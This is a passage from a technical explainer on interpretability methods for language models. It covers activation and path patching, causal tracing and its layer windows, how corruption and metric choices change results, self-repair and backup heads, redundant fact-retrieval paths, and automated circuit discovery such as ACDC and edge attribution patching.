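| Residual states after one layer, at all positions | Everything the rest of the run depends on | Nothing about that layer, because the effect is always 1 |
| Residual state after one layer, at one position | Everything written at that position so far, including what attention copied in | The information passes through this position at this depth |
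| Output of one attention or MLP block, at one position | What that block added, computed from clean inputs | This block's addition carries the information |
| Output of one head, at one position | That head's share of the attention block's addition | This head's addition carries the information |
| Output of one head, at all positions | Everything the head added across the prompt | The head matters at one or more positions |

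Patching a smaller unit improves spatial resolution, but it does not fully separate a component's effect from that of earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean activation from layer *N* comes from a run in which every earlier layer was also clean. A head may therefore have a strong effect only because it relays a result from an earlier layer. Path patching, which restores only the connection between two chosen components, can help distinguish heads that relay a result from heads that compute it.

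Patching positions separately improves temporal resolution. Zhang and Nanda did this for the attention heads of a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by copying an argument's name. Using matched prompts, with the logit difference as the metric, they found three heads in layer 0 that mattered at the name and four heads in layers 2 and 3 that mattered at the last token. Patching each head at all positions together would not have shown where in the text each one acts.

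Small units also tend to have small effects. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model compares numbers, reports that writing one clean head output into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. In the layer 14 experiments, the researchers therefore also restored the residual state from layer 13 at the same position and measured how much the head added to the effect of that restoration alone.

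The same study shows how to get timing information from whole states. Neighbouring residual states share most of their content, so a sharp rise in effect between layers is much more informative than a high effect at one layer. At the last token, average recovery rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, which suggests that the information needed for the answer mostly arrives at that token around layer 20.

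### Causal tracing and its windows

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of denoising called *causal tracing* to study how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, recalls facts. They took 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly, for example with "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". They corrupted each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", and then restored activations at one token position at a time.

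The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the whole layer-15 residual state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late-layer states at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, as expected, since the model's prediction comes from that position.

The researchers restored the output of one MLP or attention block at a time to see which blocks were responsible, but the effects were generally negligible. They concluded that the information builds up over several layers, and restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers together. The number of adjacent layers restored at once is the *tracing window*. With a window of ten, the MLP effect at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

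The 8.7 and 6.6 figures have different resolutions, since the first comes from replacing one state and the second from replacing ten MLP outputs. The MLP peak appears at layer 17 on the plot, but its window covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. In smaller models, the same window covers a larger share of the layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces causal tracing on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has only 26 layers, and also replaces ten attention outputs at a time.

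Another of Meng and colleagues' 2022 experiments gives better evidence about the order of steps. They restored a residual state at one token but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such contrast. Information about the subject in the early layers therefore still has to pass through the middle-layer MLPs before it can affect the answer, whereas by the higher layers those MLPs have already contributed. This supports locating recall in a range of layers, but not in any particular layer, and it doesn't settle where best to edit a fact.

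In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found a similar pattern in two newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with an early site dominated by MLPs and a late one dominated by attention. They still needed windows of layers to trace individual blocks, because each layer contributes little.

They also traced two masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens and let every token attend to every other. The early site was again at the subject's last token, though weaker and more spread out, so the causal mask can't be the whole explanation for why recall happens there. In a causal model, that token is the first position that can hold information from the whole name, but in a diffusion model any position can. One of the diffusion models, Dream, started from Qwen's weights and could have got the pattern from there, but the other,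 LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

### A window example

Patching a window of adjacent layers can reveal an effect that single-layer patches miss. Suppose three adjacent layers contribute 1, 2 and 1 towards the right answer, and the model gives that answer only if the sum is at least 3. The sum is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The researcher records only whether the right answer appears.

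| Layers patched | Sum after denoising | Right answer? | Sum after noising | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | No | 3 | Yes |
| Second | 2 | No | 2 | No |
| Third | 1 | No | 3 | Yes |
| First and second | 3 | Yes | 1 | No |
| Second and third | 3 | Yes | 1 | No |

Denoising any single layer has no effect, but denoising any window of two adjacent layers succeeds. Adding up the single-layer results would wrongly give zero for every window. A researcher who tested only single layers might therefore conclude that none of them matters. Testing only windows might lead them to credit one layer with an effect that requires two.

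The windows also do not show how much each layer contributes. Every denoising result would be the same if the layers contributed 1.5 each instead of 1, 2 and 1. Noising can distinguish the two cases. If the contributions are 1, 2 and 1, removing the second layer breaks the behaviour, but if they are equal, removing any one layer still leaves a total of 3.

The window is needed here only because the chosen score stays the same for any sum below the threshold. With a continuous score, such as a logit difference that rose in proportion to the sum, the single-layer effects would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which would show each layer's share directly.

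Patching windows of layers also blurs the plot. If one layer caused the entire effect, every ten-layer window containing it would show the effect, so the plot would have a plateau ten layers wide.

### How the choices change the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter. For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of matched prompts to compare two kinds of corruption in GPT-2 XL. The first was Gaussian noise, as in causal tracing. The second replaced the subject with another that had the same number of tokens, so the corrupted prompt was also an ordinary factual prompt.

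Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token, using a window of five layers, produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise but a barely visible one with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, however, the effect was up to four times more concentrated with matched prompts.

One possible reason is that noise damages the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". On clean prompts, certain late heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When they added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring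 the values of the earlier heads that guide these late heads recovered the full logit difference after corruption with a matched prompt, but only about half of it after corruption with noise.

With matched prompts, the researcher also knows what differs between the runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces information about the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces information about its language. Patching can't detect anything the two prompts share, because it is the same in both runs. If both prompts name a landmark, patching a component that recognises any landmark could have no effect, even if the component is essential.

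Changing different words in the prompt can make the same task appear to be computed in different layers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads with strong positive effects were in layers 5, 7, 8 and 9. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, the strong positive effects were only in layers 9 and 10. The first change traces how the model works out which name to give, and the second traces the name itself, which the late heads copy into the answer. Both results are correct, but each locates only part of the task's computation.

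The metric can also shift an effect from one token to another. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at all positions, still in windows of five, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 means the last token has a larger total effect than the middle tokens. When researchers corrupt the input with noise and measure the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. The evidence that recall concentrates at the subject's last token is therefore much stronger when researchers measure probability instead.

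Probability exaggerates some effects because it does not rise evenly with the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. In their example from GPT-2 medium, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and its probability around layer 17, so the same patches would give different onset layers under the two metrics. Components that work against the right answer can also be hard to detect with probability, because it cannot fall much further if the corruption has brought it close to zero.

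The logit difference avoids these problems, but it can rise because the patch lowered the wrong answer's logit, even if the right answer's logit did not increase. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

Zhang and Nanda tested windows by comparing the effect of restoring several MLP outputs together with the sum of their separate effects. In the original causal-tracing setting, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The uneven scale of probability may explain part of the difference, but joint patching typically gave at least 20% more than the sum across their combinations of metric and corruption. Layers may work together, as in the example above, or a window may keep corrupted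 information from entering between restored layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and treating any window result as the joint effect of the whole window.

The order of stages can be more robust than their exact depth. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) patches the hidden states of vision-language models, which take both images and text, as they read bar charts. Replacing one, two or four adjacent layers at a time changed the size of the effects but not their main order. Patches that corrected a swapped legend worked best in earlier layers, while those that corrected bar heights or the axis scale still worked well in later layers.

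### Following a location from image to answer

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used patching to follow information across tokens and layers. They gave three vision-language models simple scenes with three objects in a row or column, and asked questions such as whether the blue square was to the left or right of the green triangle. They also gave text descriptions of the scenes to these models and to the language models they were built on. The scene always came before the question.

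The researchers corrupted each prompt by swapping the positions of the two objects, which reverses the right answer but leaves the question unchanged. They then restored whole residual states at one layer for one group of tokens and counted how often the model again preferred the clean answer. In early to middle layers, patching worked best at the source tokens, meaning the image or its description. In middle layers, it also worked at the words in the question that name the two objects. In late layers, it worked best at the final token.

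Parts of this pattern follow from the setup. When the scene is an image, only the image tokens differ between the two inputs, so restoring all of them before the first layer recreates the clean run exactly. Restoring the final token after the last layer also guarantees the clean answer. The setup does not determine the middle stage, at the objects' names in the question, or the depth at which each site gains or loses its effect, so both findings are informative.

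A probe might still read the location from the source tokens after patching them stops having an effect. If patching them works after layer 10 but not after layer 14, the model must read essential information from them in layers 11 to 14. Patching can thus show roughly at what depth the model last makes important use of the information at a site, which probe accuracy cannot.

The researchers also tested the link between the first two stages by noising, copying corrupted source states into clean runs. The location information at the objects' names in later layers shifted towards the corrupted arrangement. Replacing all the image tokens also reversed the models' answers in 51–69% of cases, while replacing the objects' names in text descriptions reversed 10–24%. These figures are averages over every layer at which the researchers made the replacement. They understate the effect at the best layers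 because they include late layers, where the model has already retrieved the information from the source.

In a second kind of corruption, the researchers left the objects in place and swapped their names in the question, so that it asked where the triangle was relative to the square. Restoring the source tokens now had almost no effect, because they come before the question and the causal mask prevents it from affecting them. Patches worked at the objects' names and, in late layers, at the final token. This corruption traced each object's role in the comparison, which comes from the question, while the object's location comes from the scene. Information about both is present at the objects' names.

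These results support a route from the scene to the objects' names and then to the final token, at least for the correctly answered pairs that Song and colleagues kept for the analysis. They don't show exactly where the model compares the two locations, because a residual state at an object's name could carry either the inputs to that comparison or part of its result. Some of the information might also go straight from the scene to the final token. Researchers can check this by restoring the scene's states while resetting the objects' names to their corrupted states. If the answer no longer recovers, the information has to pass through those names. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses this design to test whether information from a chart's legend passes through the words that name a data series in the prompt.

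## Whether patching shows where a computation happens

A strong patching effect shows that the value at a site affects the output. Researchers often also conclude that the model does the computation there, for instance that it looks up a fact in the layers where causal tracing peaks. They can test this by changing the weights of those layers and seeing whether the model's answer changes. They can also remove a component and see whether the model still performs well without it, or let only a few chosen layers process a name.

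### Editing facts where tracing finds them

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, also built an editing method called ROME. It alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a new, false answer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default, chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at layers where its tracing effect is large.

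Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers with a window of five, and recorded the share of the lost probability that each window restored. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability *p* of the false answer:

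rewrite score = (*p*(after) − *p*(before)) / (1 − *p*(before))

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions on the results from all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

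These numbers are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The 0.947 probably comes mainly from edits to layer 28 failing.

However, the result also held on tasks with more room for variation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the same input that causal tracing uses. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

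In the study, many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 still changed them. Tracing a fact therefore does not show which layer to edit. The result also undermines the common argument that a successful edit confirms the fact's location.

Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, and that the subject's last token has a special role. ROME works better on average when it targets that token rather than others. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, in which case an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

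Park and Jo made a more lenient comparison in their two diffusion models, averaging over facts and checking whether tracing effects and editing success rise and fall at the same depths. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in deeper layers after the tracing effect had dropped.

The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for a prompt containing "is in the middle of", layer 12 for one beginning "You can find", and layer 20 for a third wording. These are single examples, and "France" could complete the third prompt as easily as "Paris". But for the Space Needle, the traced layer changed from 18 to 14 between two prompts that both required the city as the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the fact being stored in a single layer.

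### An OR case and an AND case

If several layers can supply the same fact, the model's answer depends on them roughly as a logical OR. Suppose component A is in layer 10 and component B is in layer 20, and each supports the right answer when clean and contributes nothing when corrupted. In the OR case either one is enough for the right answer, and in the AND case the model needs both.

| Components with clean values | Answer in the OR case | Answer in the AND case |
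|---|---|---|
| A and B | Right | Right |
| A only | Right | Wrong |
| B only | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |

Noising starts from the top row, and in the OR case corrupting either component alone changes nothing. Denoising starts from the bottom row, and in the AND case restoring either component alone changes nothing.

The two cases also differ in when the model has all the information it needs, which is by layer 10 in the OR case but not until layer 20 in the AND case. A researcher who tried only denoising would find full effects at both sites in the OR case, and could not tell from those effects alone that layer 20 supplies information the model already has.

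In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections by running one search with noising and another with denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find combine additively. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or the procedure will mislabel some additive connections as parts of gates.

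A backup that stays inactive until it is needed is harder to find. Suppose B reads A's output and contributes only when A's contribution is missing. B adds nothing in the clean run, so corrupting it there has no effect, and neither does copying its clean value, zero, into the corrupted run. Corrupting A also has no effect, because B takes over. Only restoring A changes the answer, so testing one component at a time never finds B. The researcher has to disable A first and then test B.

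*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, gradients and single-removal effects in the intact model.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Real models contain such backups. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found them in GPT-2 small while studying sentences like the earlier Mary and John example, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the right name into the output. When the researchers ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with uninformative values, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead.

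Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads mask the effect of ablating the name movers. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and eight known backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

To find backups, they measured each head's effect before and after ablating the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they ablated other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so these backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

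Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla answering factual prompts. In its examples, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. For ablations in the middle layers, downstream changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

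Self-repair affects conclusions about location in two ways. The ablation understates how much layer 18 normally does, and the ablated run shows layer 20 doing much more of the computation than it does in a normal run. The first problem is often manageable because the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The second is harder because the experiment changes which layer performs the computation.

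Some apparent repair occurs without any component taking over the work of the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a later neuron that reads this head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, as if something had repaired 0.7 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found neurons that behave this way.

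They also found that the final normalisation step contributes to self-repair. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual state, and the normalisation then scales up what is left. On the tokens where a head mattered most, this rescaling made up for roughly 30% of the head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Across ordinary text, self-repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better after losing a head that had been helping.

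In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two heads that normally suppress the right name and suppress it less once the name movers are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. Because an ablation removes a signal in one step, it cannot show whether a component switches on or always responds in proportion to the signal, so they varied the signal gradually.

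In the main task, the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. The researchers moved these neurons from their normal values to the values for the opposite answer. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had responses that rose or fell reliably with the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Straight lines fitted to the results at three strengths of the intervention predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the signal.

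This is good evidence that much self-repair is gradual and relies on connections that are already active in the intact model. It doesn't show that every backup opposed the answer in the intact model, because a head's contribution could be zero at the signal's normal strength and rise linearly as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose weights relate to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not apply to other components.

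*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both kinds of repair in GPT-2 XL. When ten important heads were ablated, components other than the suppressing heads contributed 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. When twenty or more were ablated, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing heads. However, their contribution is a net total over many heads and MLPs, and may include further components that had been suppressing the answer.

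### Finding the layers a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ask which layers have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Every prompt had a one-token answer that the model got right.

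The first operation, *lock*, copies the state at the name's tokens after some layer into every higher layer at the same tokens, so those layers no longer change it. The model processes the tokens after the name as usual. The sufficiency depth is the earliest layer at which the state can be locked with the model still answering "German". Counting from layer 0, it averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was 15 or even 20.

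The second operation, *isolate*, tests whether the model needs all the layers below that depth. It uses a second prompt with a name of the same type and length, here Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". To test a path through layers 4 and 8 only, the researchers feed Merkel's embedding straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 into layer 8. At the name's tokens, every skipped layer receives the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

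Trying every subset of layers would take too long, so Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from the embedding and takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In their example, jumping to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves it. The search then repeats from layer 4 and jumps to layer 8. It stops when it reaches the sufficiency depth, or earlier if locking the latest state is already enough.

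They look for an alternative path by repeating the search without the sufficiency depth as an upper limit, so the path can end anywhere in the network. The last two rows of the table come from a variant of this search without the Bill Gates activations.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean end of the primary path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Mean length of the primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
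| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean end of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Mean length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean end of the alternative path without counterfactual activations | 17.73 | 20.87 |
| Mean length of the alternative path without counterfactual activations | 8.99 | 10.69 |

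Retrieving most facts takes several layers, which counts against the idea that one layer does it. The evidence that paths skip layers is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, where two-thirds of the primary paths use every layer up to their end. The alternative paths fit the OR case, since a deeper set of layers can retrieve the fact when the usual ones have processed the wrong name. In about a third of prompts, joining the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one also gave the right answer.

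Hochman and colleagues interpret the sufficiency depth as the point where the fact is fully available at the name. The experiment doesn't establish this, because locking leaves the later tokens free, and their MLPs could still look up "German" from a state that only identifies Merkel. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found this late retrieval in prompts where the relation comes after the name.

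Another of their tests suggests that retrieval doesn't rely on one finished state alone. They put the state from the sufficiency depth into all the higher layers and gave the lower layers the activations for the other name. Llama failed on 44.5% of its primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In those cases, later tokens must also need something from the name's states in the lower layers. About 15% of all paths needed correct information from the name as early as layer 0, before the researchers expected the model to have computed the fact.

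They also used Patchscopes, the decoding method described earlier, to look for a stage on each path where the model could spell out the full name. They found one on only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. Patchscopes may have missed some, but the models don't seem to need a state that can be decoded into the name to reach the fact.

### When the search changes the depth

The end of an alternative path may not show how late the model can still work out a fact, because it could depend on the Bill Gates activations. To test how much it does, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without them. They gave the skipped layers a copy of the state from the most recent layer on the path, so no conflicting name entered the run.

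In Llama, the alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average before the change and at layer 17.73 after it. Their mean length changed little, from 9.47 to 8.99. Qwen's paths also ended later, at layer 20.87 on average instead of 18.06, and their lengths stayed similar. Layers 27 to 30 appeared in 1–3% of Llama's alternative paths before the change and in 9–15% after it.

The researchers suggest that the conflicting name forces the model to compute the fact early enough to override that name. Without a conflicting name, a search that always takes the longest possible jump ends up deeper in the network. The number of layers a fact needs may therefore be a fairly stable property of the model, while the depth at which those layers finish depends on what the experimenter puts in the gaps. The ends of the primary paths hardly moved (4.61 and 4.65 in Llama), but this is weak evidence of stability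 because locking had already capped them.

Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a greedy search can miss valid paths, and that they tried only two upper limits for where a path could end. They therefore regard their count of alternative paths as a lower bound on the model's redundancy. They also say it is unclear whether the model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in a normal run, or whether the alternative paths are left over from training. The experiments show only that these layers can serve this purpose when the researchers intervene to route the name through them.

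Hochman and colleagues propose an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recalling a fact takes several transformations of the name's state, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary one, even if the knowledge is not localised there. This fits the finding that most paths have several necessary layers, but they did not edit any weights to test the explanation.

The proposal also does not easily explain why ROME works so deep in GPT-J, where edits at layer 25 still score above 96%. If GPT-J resembles Llama and Qwen, few facts should depend on layer 25 processing the subject's name. An edit there more likely writes the new answer into a state that later tokens still attend to, which is closer to Hase and colleagues' suggestion that one layer can override the rest.

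## Circuits: edges, token positions and averaging over examples

Patching a component or a range of layers shows that information passes through it, but not which later components receive it. Researchers describe these connections as a *circuit*, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that recovers most of its performance on a task. The usual methods produce one circuit per task by combining scores over all token positions and many prompts. Both kinds of combining reduce the compute needed for the search, but they can hide differences in when and where the model performs a computation.

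### Nodes, edges and paths

The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input embeddings and the final output. An edge from *u* to *v* means that *v* reads what *u* wrote to the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, every component reads from every component in the layers below, so even small models have many edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 158 nodes and 11,467 edges in Pythia-160m, an open model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

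*Path patching* tests one connection at a time, such as the one from component *u* to component *v*. Suppose *u* writes *z*ᵤ in the clean run and *z*ᵤ* in the corrupted run. The researcher takes the clean input to *v*, subtracts *z*ᵤ and adds *z*ᵤ*. Every other component still receives *z*ᵤ directly, and the rest of the model responds only to the change in *v*'s output. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with using the method to find the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending it to any number of paths.

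Patching individual edges gives finer causal resolution than activation patching. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference through a later head and subtracts 2 through a later MLP, patching its whole output has no net effect. Patching the two edges separately reveals both effects.

### Pruning one edge at a time

Nobody can test thousands of edges by hand, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a method called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and tries removing each edge in turn, replacing what that edge carries with its value from a corrupted run. If *C* is the current circuit, ACDC removes edge *e* for good when

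KL(*p*(full) ‖ *p*(*C* without *e*)) − KL(*p*(full) ‖ *p*(*C*)) < *τ*

Here *p* is the next-token distribution, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *τ* is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller and less faithful circuit. The small increases in divergence from removing individual edges also add up. For Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.0006, but after ACDC removed 97% of the edges, the circuit's divergence from the full model was 0.50.

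ACDC's search is greedy, so each removal affects the later ones. In the OR case from the previous section, either A or B is enough for the right answer. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still supplies the answer, and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either circuit gives the right answer, but neither shows that the model had two ways to get it.

Exact patching is also slow. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows with the number of examples times the number of components. Testing every edge in Pythia-160m once on each of 1,050 examples would take about 12 million patched runs.

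### Estimating every edge at once

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) replaces these runs with a first-order approximation. Let *M* be the metric, such as the logit difference. The effect of corrupting the edge from *u* to *v* is approximately

*g*(*e*) ≈ (*z*ᵤ* − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*M*

where ∇ᵥ*M* is the gradient of the metric with respect to *v*'s input in the clean run. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes the method, the researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top *k*.

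The approximation assumes that *M* keeps changing at the same rate as the edge moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. This can fail if, for example, a neuron computes max(0, *s*) and adds the result to the logit difference. If *s* is −1 in the clean run, the neuron is off and the gradient is zero. When corrupting an edge raises *s* by 3, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, but EAP estimates no effect. EAP can also overstate the size of an effect. If *s* starts at 1 and corruption lowers it by 3, the true effect is −1, but EAP estimates −3.

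A variant, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted states. In the first case, the gradient is 0 for a third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the estimate is ⅔ × 3 = 2, which is exact. In a real model, many edges change together along the way, so the estimate is still approximate, but it is better than one from a single gradient.

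EAP also fails completely with some metrics. For example, KL divergence from the original model is zero before any edge is changed and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum. The gradient there is therefore zero, and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

Ranking edges independently can also leave both edges in the OR case out of a top-*k* circuit, whereas ACDC still keeps one. Corrupting either edge alone changes nothing, so even exact scores would be zero for both.

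### What summing over positions loses

Both methods usually keep or remove each edge for the whole prompt. The table shows three edges and three ways to combine their scores over token positions.

| Edge | Scores at individual positions | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 at one, −9 at another | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| B | +2 at one | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | +1 at each of fifteen | 15 | 15 | 1 |

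Summing ranks A last, below B, although A has by far the strongest effect at a single position. It ranks C first, although C has little effect at any position. The sum is still a fair estimate of the effect of corrupting an edge at every position at once, since A's two effects then nearly cancel, but it is a poor guide to whether the model uses the edge at some position.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of cancellation across positions in GPT-2 small on the name task, known as indirect object identification. They ranked all edges twice, once by summing absolute scores over positions and once by summing signed scores. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, and the lists differed by 3.9%.

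For overestimation, the problem with edge C, Haklay and colleagues compared ranking edges by the sum of their absolute scores with ranking them by the largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. The choice of aggregation therefore changes which edges look important. Because this comparison doesn't establish which ranking gives the better circuit, they also built circuits that treat each position separately.

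One extension of edge attribution patching (EAP) adds edges between token positions, which ordinary EAP leaves out. It replaces one of an attention head's query, key or value vectors with the corresponding vector from the corrupted input, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. Only the effect of the steps after the head is approximated. An edge can then represent a head moving information from, for example, the fourth token to the ninth.

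The test prompts included "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. The position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. This is good evidence that the ordinary circuits contained many edges at positions where the task did not need them.

### Token spans as a compromise

Token positions are easy to compare across prompts that share a template. In ordinary text, the sixth token might be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in the next. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a *schema*, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject span, though they differ in length.

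The method computes edge scores at individual tokens, adds up the scores of edges that connect the same pair of spans, and averages these totals over the prompts. It then selects a circuit in which each span counts as one position. To test the circuit, the researchers expand every span back into its tokens and corrupt all edges outside the circuit.

The temporal resolution is therefore one span. Scores within a span are added with their signs, so +10 and −9 on two tokens of the same name still sum to only +1. Every prompt must also contain the same spans in the same order, so an active sentence that starts with the agent can't, for example, be combined with a passive one that ends with it.

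Where the span boundaries fall can affect how faithful a circuit is. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas with and without information about which tokens most influenced the model being studied. For the war prompts, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span without this information, but separated the first two digits from the last two with it, as the human-designed schema did. The coarser schema gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but more faithful ones at larger sizes. Across the tasks, schemas that used the information did about as well as human ones. Span-based circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-free ones.

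### What an average over prompts describes

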